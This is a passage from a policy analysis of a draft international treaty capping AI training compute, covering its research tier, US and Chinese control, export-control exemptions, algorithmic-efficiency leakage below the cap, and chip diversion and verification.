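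The November draft restricts research less than the September text did. The September text restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and all training methods designed for ordinary consumer hardware. The second restriction would have hurt universities in particular, because researchers without large machines often look for methods that work on small ones. The November version of Article VIII also adds a paragraph that permits and encourages work on applications such as medicine and climate.

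The November draft makes permission for medium-sized runs harder to get. Under the September text, a researcher could expect an answer or a notice of delay within 30 days, and the government could appeal an excessive delay. The agency would have shared information about a declared run only if it found a violation, while the technical body in the November draft passes it to the US and Chinese governments.

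The November draft changes governance just as much. Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty gave the five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats on the treaty's council and had the treaty's other members elect ten more countries for two-year terms. All members would have contributed to the budget, whereas in the November draft only council members pay.

MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the agreement's main numbers, approval by inspectors and the exceptions for specialised training. It leaves out the list of approved techniques, presumably for brevity, so anyone who read only the summary would miss one of the strictest rules for academic computer scientists.

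### Scientific freedom

Many scientists would object to any treaty that let officials decide which ideas a university may study or publish. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on computing alone would not work, because better algorithms would let people build the same dangerous system with fewer and fewer chips, until governments had to monitor home computers. They think a narrow restriction on research now would prevent much wider surveillance later.

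Scher also answers people who tell him that nobody could ban AI research. He calls the idea of a ban "only a little crazy" and points out that other sciences already have such rules. Governments have banned the development of biological and chemical weapons. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and export controls stop academics from sharing some findings with foreign colleagues. He thinks AI researchers find a ban unthinkable mainly because their field has had almost no regulation.

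These precedents show that governments can restrict research, but most cover a much smaller part of their field than restrictions on AI training research would. A chemist can spend a whole career on work that the rules on nerve agents never affect, but improving training methods is central to machine learning. The legal position in the United States is also uncertain, as Scher acknowledges. The main case on nuclear secrets, *United States v. The Progressive*, ended without a binding ruling, and so did *Bernstein v. United States*, on the publication of encryption software. His talk includes a milder example that looks easier to follow. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, without making the experiments illegal. A funding pause would suit academic research, but it would do little to stop a company that funds its own.

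Scher also describes checking compliance with a research ban as one of the plan's big uncertainties, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the prohibited work. The ban would fully restrict universities that obeyed it, but some of the groups it was meant to stop might go unnoticed.

### American and Chinese control

The draft would give the United States and China a veto over research in other countries. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP on its own machine would need approval from both governments, and Brazil would have no vote. Both governments could also see the project's code and data before publication. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Countries outside the agreement would have great difficulty buying AI chips.

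Scher and colleagues reply that this reflects where the power already is. They argue that the United States and China lead AI development, that no agreement would work without them, and that neither would trust an inspectorate it did not control. A small council can also change the rules quickly as the technology changes, and admit more countries later. They answer the worry that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments by arguing that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence.

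This explains why both countries need a veto over the cap and full access to inspection results, but it is a weaker reason to require their signatures on every medium-sized academic run. The September text would have left those decisions to an international agency, and the two powers could still have used their own intelligence services to check its work. A compromise might let the technical body approve ordinary university projects and give the two governments a fixed period to object.

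### Cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They do not estimate the cost to universities, which would include staff and security equipment at every declared facility, and computing time lost while projects wait for approval or inspectors keep machines switched off. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the chips in a supercomputer with 10,000 H100-equivalents cost around $310 million. If they last four years, each day of shutdown wastes about $210,000 of their value. The council's members would fund the coalition's regular budget, but the draft does not require anyone to compensate a university for a shutdown.

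The paper's main reply is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify costs of this kind, and that governments spend heavily to reduce much smaller risks in other industries. It also points out that a stricter agreement could have banned new chips or required existing ones to be destroyed. The draft agreement lets people keep using chips, and better monitoring technology should reduce the number of inspections.

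This argument will not convince someone who thinks extinction is far less likely than 10%. Even for someone who accepts that estimate, it supports the cap better than the approval procedure at 10^22 FLOP, where the authors consider current models harmless. They want oversight at that level mainly to follow progress and leave a margin for surprises. Simple notification, with an occasional test of the finished model, would provide much of the same information about runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and university groups could start training without waiting for two inspectors.

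## Exemptions for research and small clusters in national rules, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 a US rule required notification rather than approval for small buyers of AI chips. No treaty has tested a permitted research tier, so national rules like this one are the closest official examples of how governments exempt small or academic users. They are imperfect examples because none of them caps training. Export rules control who may obtain chips, and the AI laws of New York and the European Union mostly place duties on developers.

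### The small-order exception of January 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Buyers based in 18 allied countries and territories, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could import any number of chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Another exception, called Low Processing Performance, covered small orders from most other countries. Neither exception applied to China, Russia or other countries under American arms embargoes.

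The small-order exception let each buyer receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, and the draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same measure to compare chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the yearly limit was about 1,700 H100s, which would cost roughly $53 million at the draft's chip price.

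The conditions were mostly paperwork:

- The buyer certified that the order would not take it over the yearly limit, counting shipments from all sellers. The exporter passed this certificate to the government within 30 days of the shipment.
- The exporter reported shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.
- The buyer told the government when it reached the limit.
- The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor.

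Nobody had to inspect the chips or report what they computed. The general bans on military and other prohibited uses still applied.

The exception did not require a buyer to be a university, so a bank or an advertising company could have used it on the same terms. The White House fact sheet issued with the rule listed universities, medical institutions and research organisations as typical of those who place small orders. PYMNTS's *Data Centers, AI Rules, Chip Limits and OpenAI Talks Policy*, a news report, described the buyers in much the same way. Officials therefore expected the exception to help academics.

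The exemption would have covered nearly any university department but not a national supercomputing centre. Switzerland was not among the 18 allied countries, so a Swiss centre that wanted 10,000 H100s in one year would have needed a licence. Those chips have a total processing performance of about 158 million, a fifth of the 790 million that the rule allotted to each country outside the 18 for licensed imports from 2025 to 2027. The US government could double a country's allotment in return for security promises. A centre could also apply for approved status, which came with a much larger allowance. Approved status would have been the rule's closest equivalent to a declared facility, because it depended on security measures that the government could verify.

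The rule controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced models, but it also exempted any model whose parameters were already public. An academic group that released its model would have needed no export licence for it. Such an exemption would be much harder to defend under a treaty meant to stop dangerous models from spreading.

The government never enforced the rule. Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the government was withdrawing it. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the head of the agency told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Because exporters never had to comply,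 there is no record of how many universities would have used the exception, whether buyers would have certified honestly, or whether officials would have noticed false certifications.

### The draft withdrawn in March 2026

In early 2026 American officials considered a replacement with a stricter exemption. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report published in The Indian Express, described a draft under which even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To avoid one, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the recipient would have to accept software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.

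Larger buyers would have faced more conditions. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their own government to give assurances to the American government. American export officials might have visited installations of up to 200,000 chips, and for larger installations the American government considered asking for security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* described the lowest tier differently, as faster approval for shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s, a recent NVIDIA chip. The difference matters to a university because it would still need permission to buy under fast approval, but not under an exemption. The government never published the draft, so it is unclear which account is closer to the text.

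The software condition is the most interesting part for a treaty because a lock on connections would limit what the chips could do together after delivery, as the rule against joining small clusters does in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The 2025 exception limited what a buyer could acquire in a year, so a buyer could have built up several thousand chips over a few years. The lock would also make diverted chips less useful in a large cluster, provided it still worked.

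The exemption's usefulness to a university depends on whether the software lock would let chips within one installation work together. A university that buys 800 chips usually wants to run some jobs on all of them at once. If the lock only kept those chips from connecting to additional ones, it would hardly affect the university. If it also kept them from working together, the exemption would be nearly useless for climate simulations or for training anything but small models. Reuters' description fits either reading. The exporter would also have to check that the software was still running, and the reports do not explain how.

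Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent chips from being diverted to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the licence requirements were too broad because they applied worldwide, and he worried that the administration wanted to use them to bargain with allies. The draft disappeared from the government's list of pending rules in March. According to Tom's Hardware, an official told Reuters that it had never been more than an early draft.

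### The rule in force since November 2026

The next rule did become law. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect on publication four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it binds exporters immediately, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

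The rule's threshold is 12 million TPP, less than half the 2025 figure. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s. Unlike the 2025 limit, the threshold applies to the computing power that a data centre outside the United States provides to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Above it, anyone who supplies advanced chips to that data centre needs a licence if they know about the arrangement. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to import.

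A university in Germany can therefore own 5,000 H100s and stay far below the threshold, as long as it does not supply much computing to such companies. However, the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the agency sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The summary of the rule gives no exemption for small orders, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule formally removes the small-order exception of 2025. A department in São Paulo that could have bought 1,700 H100s a year under the 2025 rule may now need a licence for a single server.

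The data centre control gives research users no special treatment. It has no licence exceptions, and its only exclusion by purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to customers. To qualify, the computing must serve only that purpose, and a report must be filed online. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The same argument could apply to most climate models, but the rule has no equivalent exclusion for them.

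Under the control, an academic computing centre that sells spare time to industry may have to show its chip supplier how it screens its customers. If the centre refuses, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Sites that operate as one pooled resource count together, so a network of university machines could reach the threshold jointly. Holland & Knight point out that the control also extends to customers from other countries who train, or help train, models for a Chinese company, so a European laboratory that trained a model with a Chinese firm might be covered. It is less clear whether a Chinese university counts as a covered customer, since the official text refers to "companies" in some places and to an "entity" in others, but a cautious data centre would assume that it does.

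A small data centre well below the new threshold of 12 million TPP could still need a licence if the agency's reading of a 2023 rule is right. The agency now argues that this rule has always required a licence where a Chinese company is a data centre's main remote user, meaning that it takes more than half of the computing. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

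### "Small" by the standards of export control

These limits are much higher than the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The table converts each limit into H100-equivalents and shows how long that many chips would take to complete a training run at the draft's cap, using the same assumptions as the earlier training times.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
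| Registration line in the November 2025 draft agreement | 16 | 2 years |
| November 2026 rule, 12 million TPP | 758 | 15 days |
| January 2025 rule, 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | 7 days |
| Early 2026 draft, if the limit was 1,000 GB300s | 3,400 | 3.4 days |

The last of these times is probably too short, because part of the GB300's rating comes from low-precision arithmetic, which not every training run can use. Even so, each of the American limits would allow a machine that could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP within about two weeks.

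The 2025 exemption suited a policy of slowing access to the largest models. The rule described its exempt quantities as well below what the most advanced models need, and in 2025 such models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, over a hundred times the cap in the draft agreement. A cluster of 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The same exemption would not work in a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP unless someone checked what each exempt machine did, and exemptions are supposed to avoid such checks.

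The rules also differ in how they add chips together. The 2025 rule counted by owner, so two universities that shared a building could each have bought up to the limit. The draft agreement counts by location, whoever owns the chips. Counting by owner is easier for an exporter, who knows the customer but may not know what else is in the building. Counting by location and connections is more useful for limiting training, and the November 2026 rule moves in that direction by counting linked sites together.

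### Exemptions by type of user in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act exempt research based on who does it or what it is for, and neither exemption limits how much compute the research can use.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not treat accredited colleges and universities as developers to the extent that they are doing academic research. The exemption depends on the activity as well as the institution, so a university that trained a model for a commercial partner could lose it for that project. A private research institute without accreditation would not qualify, even for academic research.

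The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No university has paid for a run of that size, so the exemption has almost no effect even though it has no limit. This may be why it was easy to grant. In a treaty that required approval starting at 10^22 FLOP, the same wording would exempt a large amount of work.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. This covers company laboratories as well as universities. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, but a model that meets the terms of Article 2(6) is outside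 the Act regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

The "sole purpose" condition in Article 2(6) is demanding. The Swiss universities behind Apertus released it for anyone to use, including companies, so they probably could not rely on the exclusion for the published model. A university that kept a model in its own laboratory for experiments could rely on it, but the law would apply once the model reached other users.

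Excluding research is sensible in a law about products, because most of the harms it addresses, such as an unfair decision about a job application, happen when people use a system. Training caps are also meant to address the risks of unreleased models, including those in university laboratories. A research exclusion with no ceiling would undo a training cap, since a state could train a model of any size and describe the work as science, much as India described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful.

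The European wording could still be useful below a cap. A treaty might let anyone train a model with up to 10^23 FLOP on notification alone, provided the model was used only for research and stayed inside the laboratory, so academics would not have to wait for inspectors. Release would require approval, because copies cannot be recalled afterward. This rule would be less suited to groups that aim to publish a model than to groups that study how models learn. Inspectors would also have to trust each laboratory's security, which is weak at many universities.

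### Where diplomacy stands

No government is known to have formally proposed an international cap on training compute, with or without a research tier. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed the draft by Scher and colleagues, which depends on both countries.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI more formally. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement, issued a day later, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). As reported, neither announcement included limits on training or terms for research.

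American agencies now write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", under an executive order cited in the November export rule. The rule applies the term to ordinary AI chips and even to programs that recommend products. The American name for the dialogue therefore overstates the common ground with the treaty drafters, since a dialogue with that name could be about any AI policy and need not concern systems more capable than people.

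An incident channel could still be a first step towards the inspections a treaty would need, because both require each side to tell the other about failures it would rather hide. But less than two months after announcing the channel, the United States tightened limits on the computing Chinese companies can rent.

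## Leakage: what could be built below the cap

If the United States and China agreed to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would limit the number of operations in a training run but not the capability of the resulting model. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap would permit more capable models every year, even if every university and company obeyed it. Some of this research may come from the permitted tier itself. How serious the problem is depends on how fast the required computation falls and whether it would keep falling under a treaty.

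### How fast training gets cheaper

Most later work starts from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and co-authors, 2024), which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

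Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at six times a year. They placed 179 models on one capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and described each model's capability C as

C = k × log(training total) + b

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k they needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta's Llama series, with an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. Small changes in k make a large difference here. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and with statistical error the range runs from 1 to 50.

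MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the draft agreement's lead author, gives a much higher figure. It estimates how much less computation other developers need each year to match an existing model. For each level on a benchmark index, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement fell 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

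Catching up is faster partly because developers can use the first model to help train the second. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. Ho and Denain's group excluded distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher included them because developers will normally use whatever models exist. He also counted gains from post-training and used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, so some of the gain he measured comes from computation that developers have shifted from training to use. Training aimed at the benchmarks may also have raised newer models' scores.

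Scher's individual lines fall by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which a commenter on his post took as a sign that the method is unreliable. Yet the two made similar forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released in September 2025 and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected that a year later someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the commenter expected 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Both figures are well below the cap, which the original model would have exceeded almost fourfold.

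By 2026, Ho's best guess for all stages of training together was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower estimate of twofold to sixfold, from a 2024 study. The evidence supports a severalfold yearly rate fairly well, but not a more precise figure.

### What the rates do to a cap and to sixteen chips

If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. The table shows the effect of each rate. The last column starts from two years, the time 16 H100-equivalents now need to perform 10^24 FLOP.

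| Gain per year | After one year, 10^24 FLOP matches today's | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches today's 10^26 | After one year, 16 chips match today's 10^24 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 8 months |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 2.6 years | 4 months |
| 16 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 20 months | 6.5 weeks |
| 60 times | 6 × 10^25 | 13 months | 12 days |

The two higher rates apply only until developers match the best existing models. Scher measured how fast developers caught up with models that already existed, and under a cap nobody could legally train a stronger one for others to copy. Surpassing those models would depend on progress at the frontier, which is probably slower. The higher rates are still relevant if the worry is that a small laboratory could reproduce what a large company built before the agreement.

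The 16-chip threshold leaves a smaller margin than the cap. Scher and colleagues exempted clusters this small because they are slow, but even if algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, in three years a 16-chip cluster could match a 10^24 FLOP training run done today in 27 days.

Something like this has already happened at low capability levels. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The smallest training run that a major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the draft agreement, the earlier run would have needed two inspectors, while the later one, roughly two years on, would have needed no permission. The fall was about 50-fold among major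 developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Nobody would call a model dangerous for reaching this score, but the score at which models become dangerous is unknown.

### Whether progress would continue under a cap

These rates come from a period in which developers trained ever larger models, and a cap would end that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect much slower progress afterwards. The researchers removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed. The improvements they tested explained an efficiency gain of less than 10 times, and others in the literature explained a further gain of less than 10 times. Ho and his co-authors had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023.

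They attribute most of the remainder to a few improvements that help more as runs get larger, mainly the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's reading of their data. If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at larger scale, which a cap would stop. But they extrapolated a long way, from experiments below about 10^18 FLOP to 10^23, and left out post-training and most gains from better data.

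The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a simple model of an extreme case in which capabilities stop rising once computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become. It also gives the best counter-argument, which is that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. Under a cap they would look for methods that work in small runs, and the fall that Mertens and colleagues measured suggests that such methods exist.

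A university group limited to small machines might have trouble finding the most important algorithmic advances. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. But the group could publish a promising idea without knowing whether it works at scale, and someone with a larger machine could test it.

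### Training spread over many sites

Small clusters would also matter more if their owners could combine them over the internet. During training, chips process a batch of data, adjust the model slightly and share the adjustment with all the others. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips do this several times a second, which is hard over long distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that need far less communication. These could let large companies link distant data centres and let volunteers train a model together over ordinary connections.

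One of the largest projects of the second kind is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and co-authors trained over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one another. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites it as evidence that the field is advancing. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Apertus, training a model of this size passes 10^22 FLOP after about 23 billion tokens, very little text for so large a model, and reaches 10^24 after about 2.3 trillion. Training over the internet has therefore reached a scale at which the draft agreement would require approval.

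Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that decentralised training projects were growing about 20-fold a year. It concluded that training at the scale of the largest models is technically feasible for them, but that they are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade. This is less reassuring for a low cap, because the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap in the draft agreement. At 20-fold annual growth, a project would reach the cap about 18 months before it reached 10^26 FLOP.

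If spreading the work across clusters lost no efficiency, 24 clusters of 16 chips could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. In practice, spreading it does lose some efficiency, and the draft forbids joining exempt clusters. The leakage is that methods for spreading the work make small clusters more useful to violators. Scher and Thiergart warned that a ban would itself give a government that wanted to hide a large run good reason to spread it out.

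Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which the draft already does, or lowering the 16-chip threshold. He also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He concedes that a capable violator might evade the providers' checks, and a lower threshold would make enforcement more intrusive.

### Released models and computation at the time of use

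A laboratory that starts from a released model benefits from all the computation used to train it. The draft therefore limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, but that may still allow a great deal. Scher believes that most of the models in his data used less than a tenth as much computation in post-training as in pre-training. If so, 10^23 FLOP would have been enough to post-train most models pre-trained with up to 10^24 FLOP. Some newer models, such as xAI's Grok 4, used much more post-training relative to pre-training.

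Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training technique typically improves performance as much as multiplying training computation by 5 to 30 would, and that for the first reasoning models the equivalent gain was about tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a tenfold gain would make it match, at least on those tests, a model trained with thirty times the computation the cap allows. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to estimate a yearly trend.

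Distillation gives a new model some of the same benefit without changing the old one. Aguirre's counting method would cover this because it includes the computation behind every earlier model.

Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which a limit on training does not prevent. Barnett answers that if dangerous results needed a great deal of this computation, people would need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This answer depends on dangerous results being expensive to produce. Scher points to a study in which language models developed working cyber exploits at an average cost of about $24 each, and argues that such costs are small compared with what many criminals can spend.

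An exempt laboratory would also probably have enough memory to run almost any of the largest open models. Barnett puts the size of their parameters at around one terabyte, and the draft exempts clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The drafters accept this for existing models, which they consider safe enough to use. The exemption would become a serious gap if a permitted project released a dangerous model, because thousands of small clusters could run it.

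### Doubts about counting operations at all

Some critics think computation is the wrong thing to limit. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relation between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments then used them would probably fail to reduce risk.

Later measurements support part of her case. Mertens and colleagues found that training computation explained only about a third of the differences in score between models. Even among models from the same company, after correcting for release date, one at the 90th percentile used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. But at the frontier, computation accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. A cap is therefore a fairly good way to stop anyone from building the most capable model of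 the day, but it does a poor job of separating safe models from unsafe ones below the cap, where the whole research tier lies.

Supporters of thresholds mostly concede that training compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and expect that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training and use. Hooker's argument is a stronger objection to treating models below a threshold as safe than to having a threshold, because inspectors can check little besides training compute before a model exists.

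### *The Closing Window*

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, asks when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI development at all. His paper, which has no numerical model, assumes that governments would want to carry out the draft's rules and lists 15 developments that could make this harder or impossible. Four of them weaken the training cap: distributed training, more efficient training, new approaches such as longer reasoning, and the failure of research restrictions. The others concern untracked chips, dangerous models that already exist, and politics.

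Barnett then marks which developments cause or worsen others and how easily governments could reverse them. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress. This progress reduces the compute needed for training, which makes distributed training more dangerous and can lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments also have to control its use, which is much harder than controlling training because a few chips can run the model and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

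He gives no date. He argues that there are no clear "points of no return", because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. But he thinks governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling computation if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the timing is. Suppose that such a model would take 10^26 FLOP to train today. One H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the compute required would have to fall by a factor of about 3,200 for one chip to train the model in that time. That would take about seven years if the requirement fell threefold each year, three and a half if it fell tenfold, and two if it fell 60-fold. An H100 is faster than a consumer chip and the starting figure is a guess, but most of the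 uncertainty comes from the rate of progress, which researchers have not been able to estimate precisely.

The paper also assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett defines the term broadly to include models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor or that somebody could modify into a dangerous model. If a released model already met that definition, exempting small clusters would be a mistake from the start. Readers who doubt that any model will soon meet it have little reason to share Barnett's urgency.

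Barnett wants governments to act early because the warning signs may come too late. One of his recommendations is to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres instead. This would affect universities before any treaty existed.

### Lower caps, approved techniques and research limits

Supporters of the draft reply that its limits are not fixed. MIRI explains that the technical body could use an emergency power, like the one in the September text, to immediately change the cap, the 16-chip line and the boundaries of restricted research.

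Lower limits would answer the objection, but they would soon restrict ordinary research. Suppose the technical body cut the cap just fast enough to keep the permitted capability constant. If training efficiency tripled each year, the cap would fall below the compute used to train the smaller Apertus model within four months, and to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the cap would be 10^21 FLOP after three years, a tenth of what the draft now allows without approval. The chip line has less room to fall. At the slower rate, it would drop from 16 chips to five after a year and to about one after two and a half years. Lowering it to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues have considered, would offset eight months of progress at three times a year, or two months at 60 times a year.

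The cuts could be smaller if the other rules slowed progress. The list of approved techniques would keep new methods out of runs above 10^22 FLOP until officials accepted them. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this approach, because the most important improvements seem to help mainly in large runs. A list of techniques is less useful against better data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the recent progress. Inspectors could read a training set, but they might not recognise that training on it would produce a capable general model with less compute.

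Barnett thinks governments would probably also need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would like these restrictions to be narrow, but admits that they would be hard to verify and that AI systems able to do research would make limits on human researchers much less effective.

Research would also continue in countries outside the agreement. MIRI expects that a country with few chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage in computing. This fits the evidence that progress depends on scale, but it is harder to reconcile with Scher's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 20-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold advantage would last about 18 months, at least against a country trying to copy existing models.

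These measures would protect the cap by shrinking the research that the tier was meant to preserve. Lower limits would first stop public projects such as Apertus, then ordinary university training runs. The list of techniques and the research restrictions would also prevent work on training methods. After a few years of rapid progress, academics who study general-purpose AI might be able to do little more than examine finished models.

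Lowering the general cap need not restrict narrow scientific models as much. A way to train language models with less compute does not make a model that identifies birds more dangerous, and Barnett would still permit training in narrow, safe fields. A technical body that kept lowering the cap could exempt such work, but it would then have to judge many more cases by their purpose.

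## Diversion: chips and machine time leaving declared research use

Lower caps and research limits work only if people obey them. People can break the rules by running a prohibited job at a declared facility, moving its chips to another site, or never declaring a cluster.

This division is close to the taxonomy of Koopmanschap and Barten, who also treat tracking newly made chips as a separate problem. The eight proposals and verification studies they compared focus mostly on monitored sites and offer less on new or hidden chips.

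### Which checks survive a falling cap

As training becomes more efficient, monitoring under an agreement has to cover smaller and smaller clusters, so Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size at which each kind of enforcement stops working.

They think monitoring of declared sites would still work. Inspectors and instruments monitor each chip separately, so a chip in a small cluster is no harder to monitor than one in a large cluster. If the workload checks fail, someone can still cut the power. Monitoring more sites would cost more, but the method would be the same. This applies only to AI chips, since older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security.

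They are also fairly confident that new chips could be tracked, because so few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Authorities could follow every chip from the factory to the facility that installs it, refuse transfers to anywhere else, and halt production at factories that cannot be tracked. The paper identifies no cluster size at which tracking stops working, although stealing chips in transit becomes more worthwhile when a violator needs only a few. Small secret factories might become feasible one day, but a factory would still be easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

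Smaller hidden clusters are harder to find because they leave fewer signs. Information on large clusters is also incomplete. The facilities that Epoch AI identified hold only about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a named owner, and attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that authorities could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 10,000 clusters of 100 chips.

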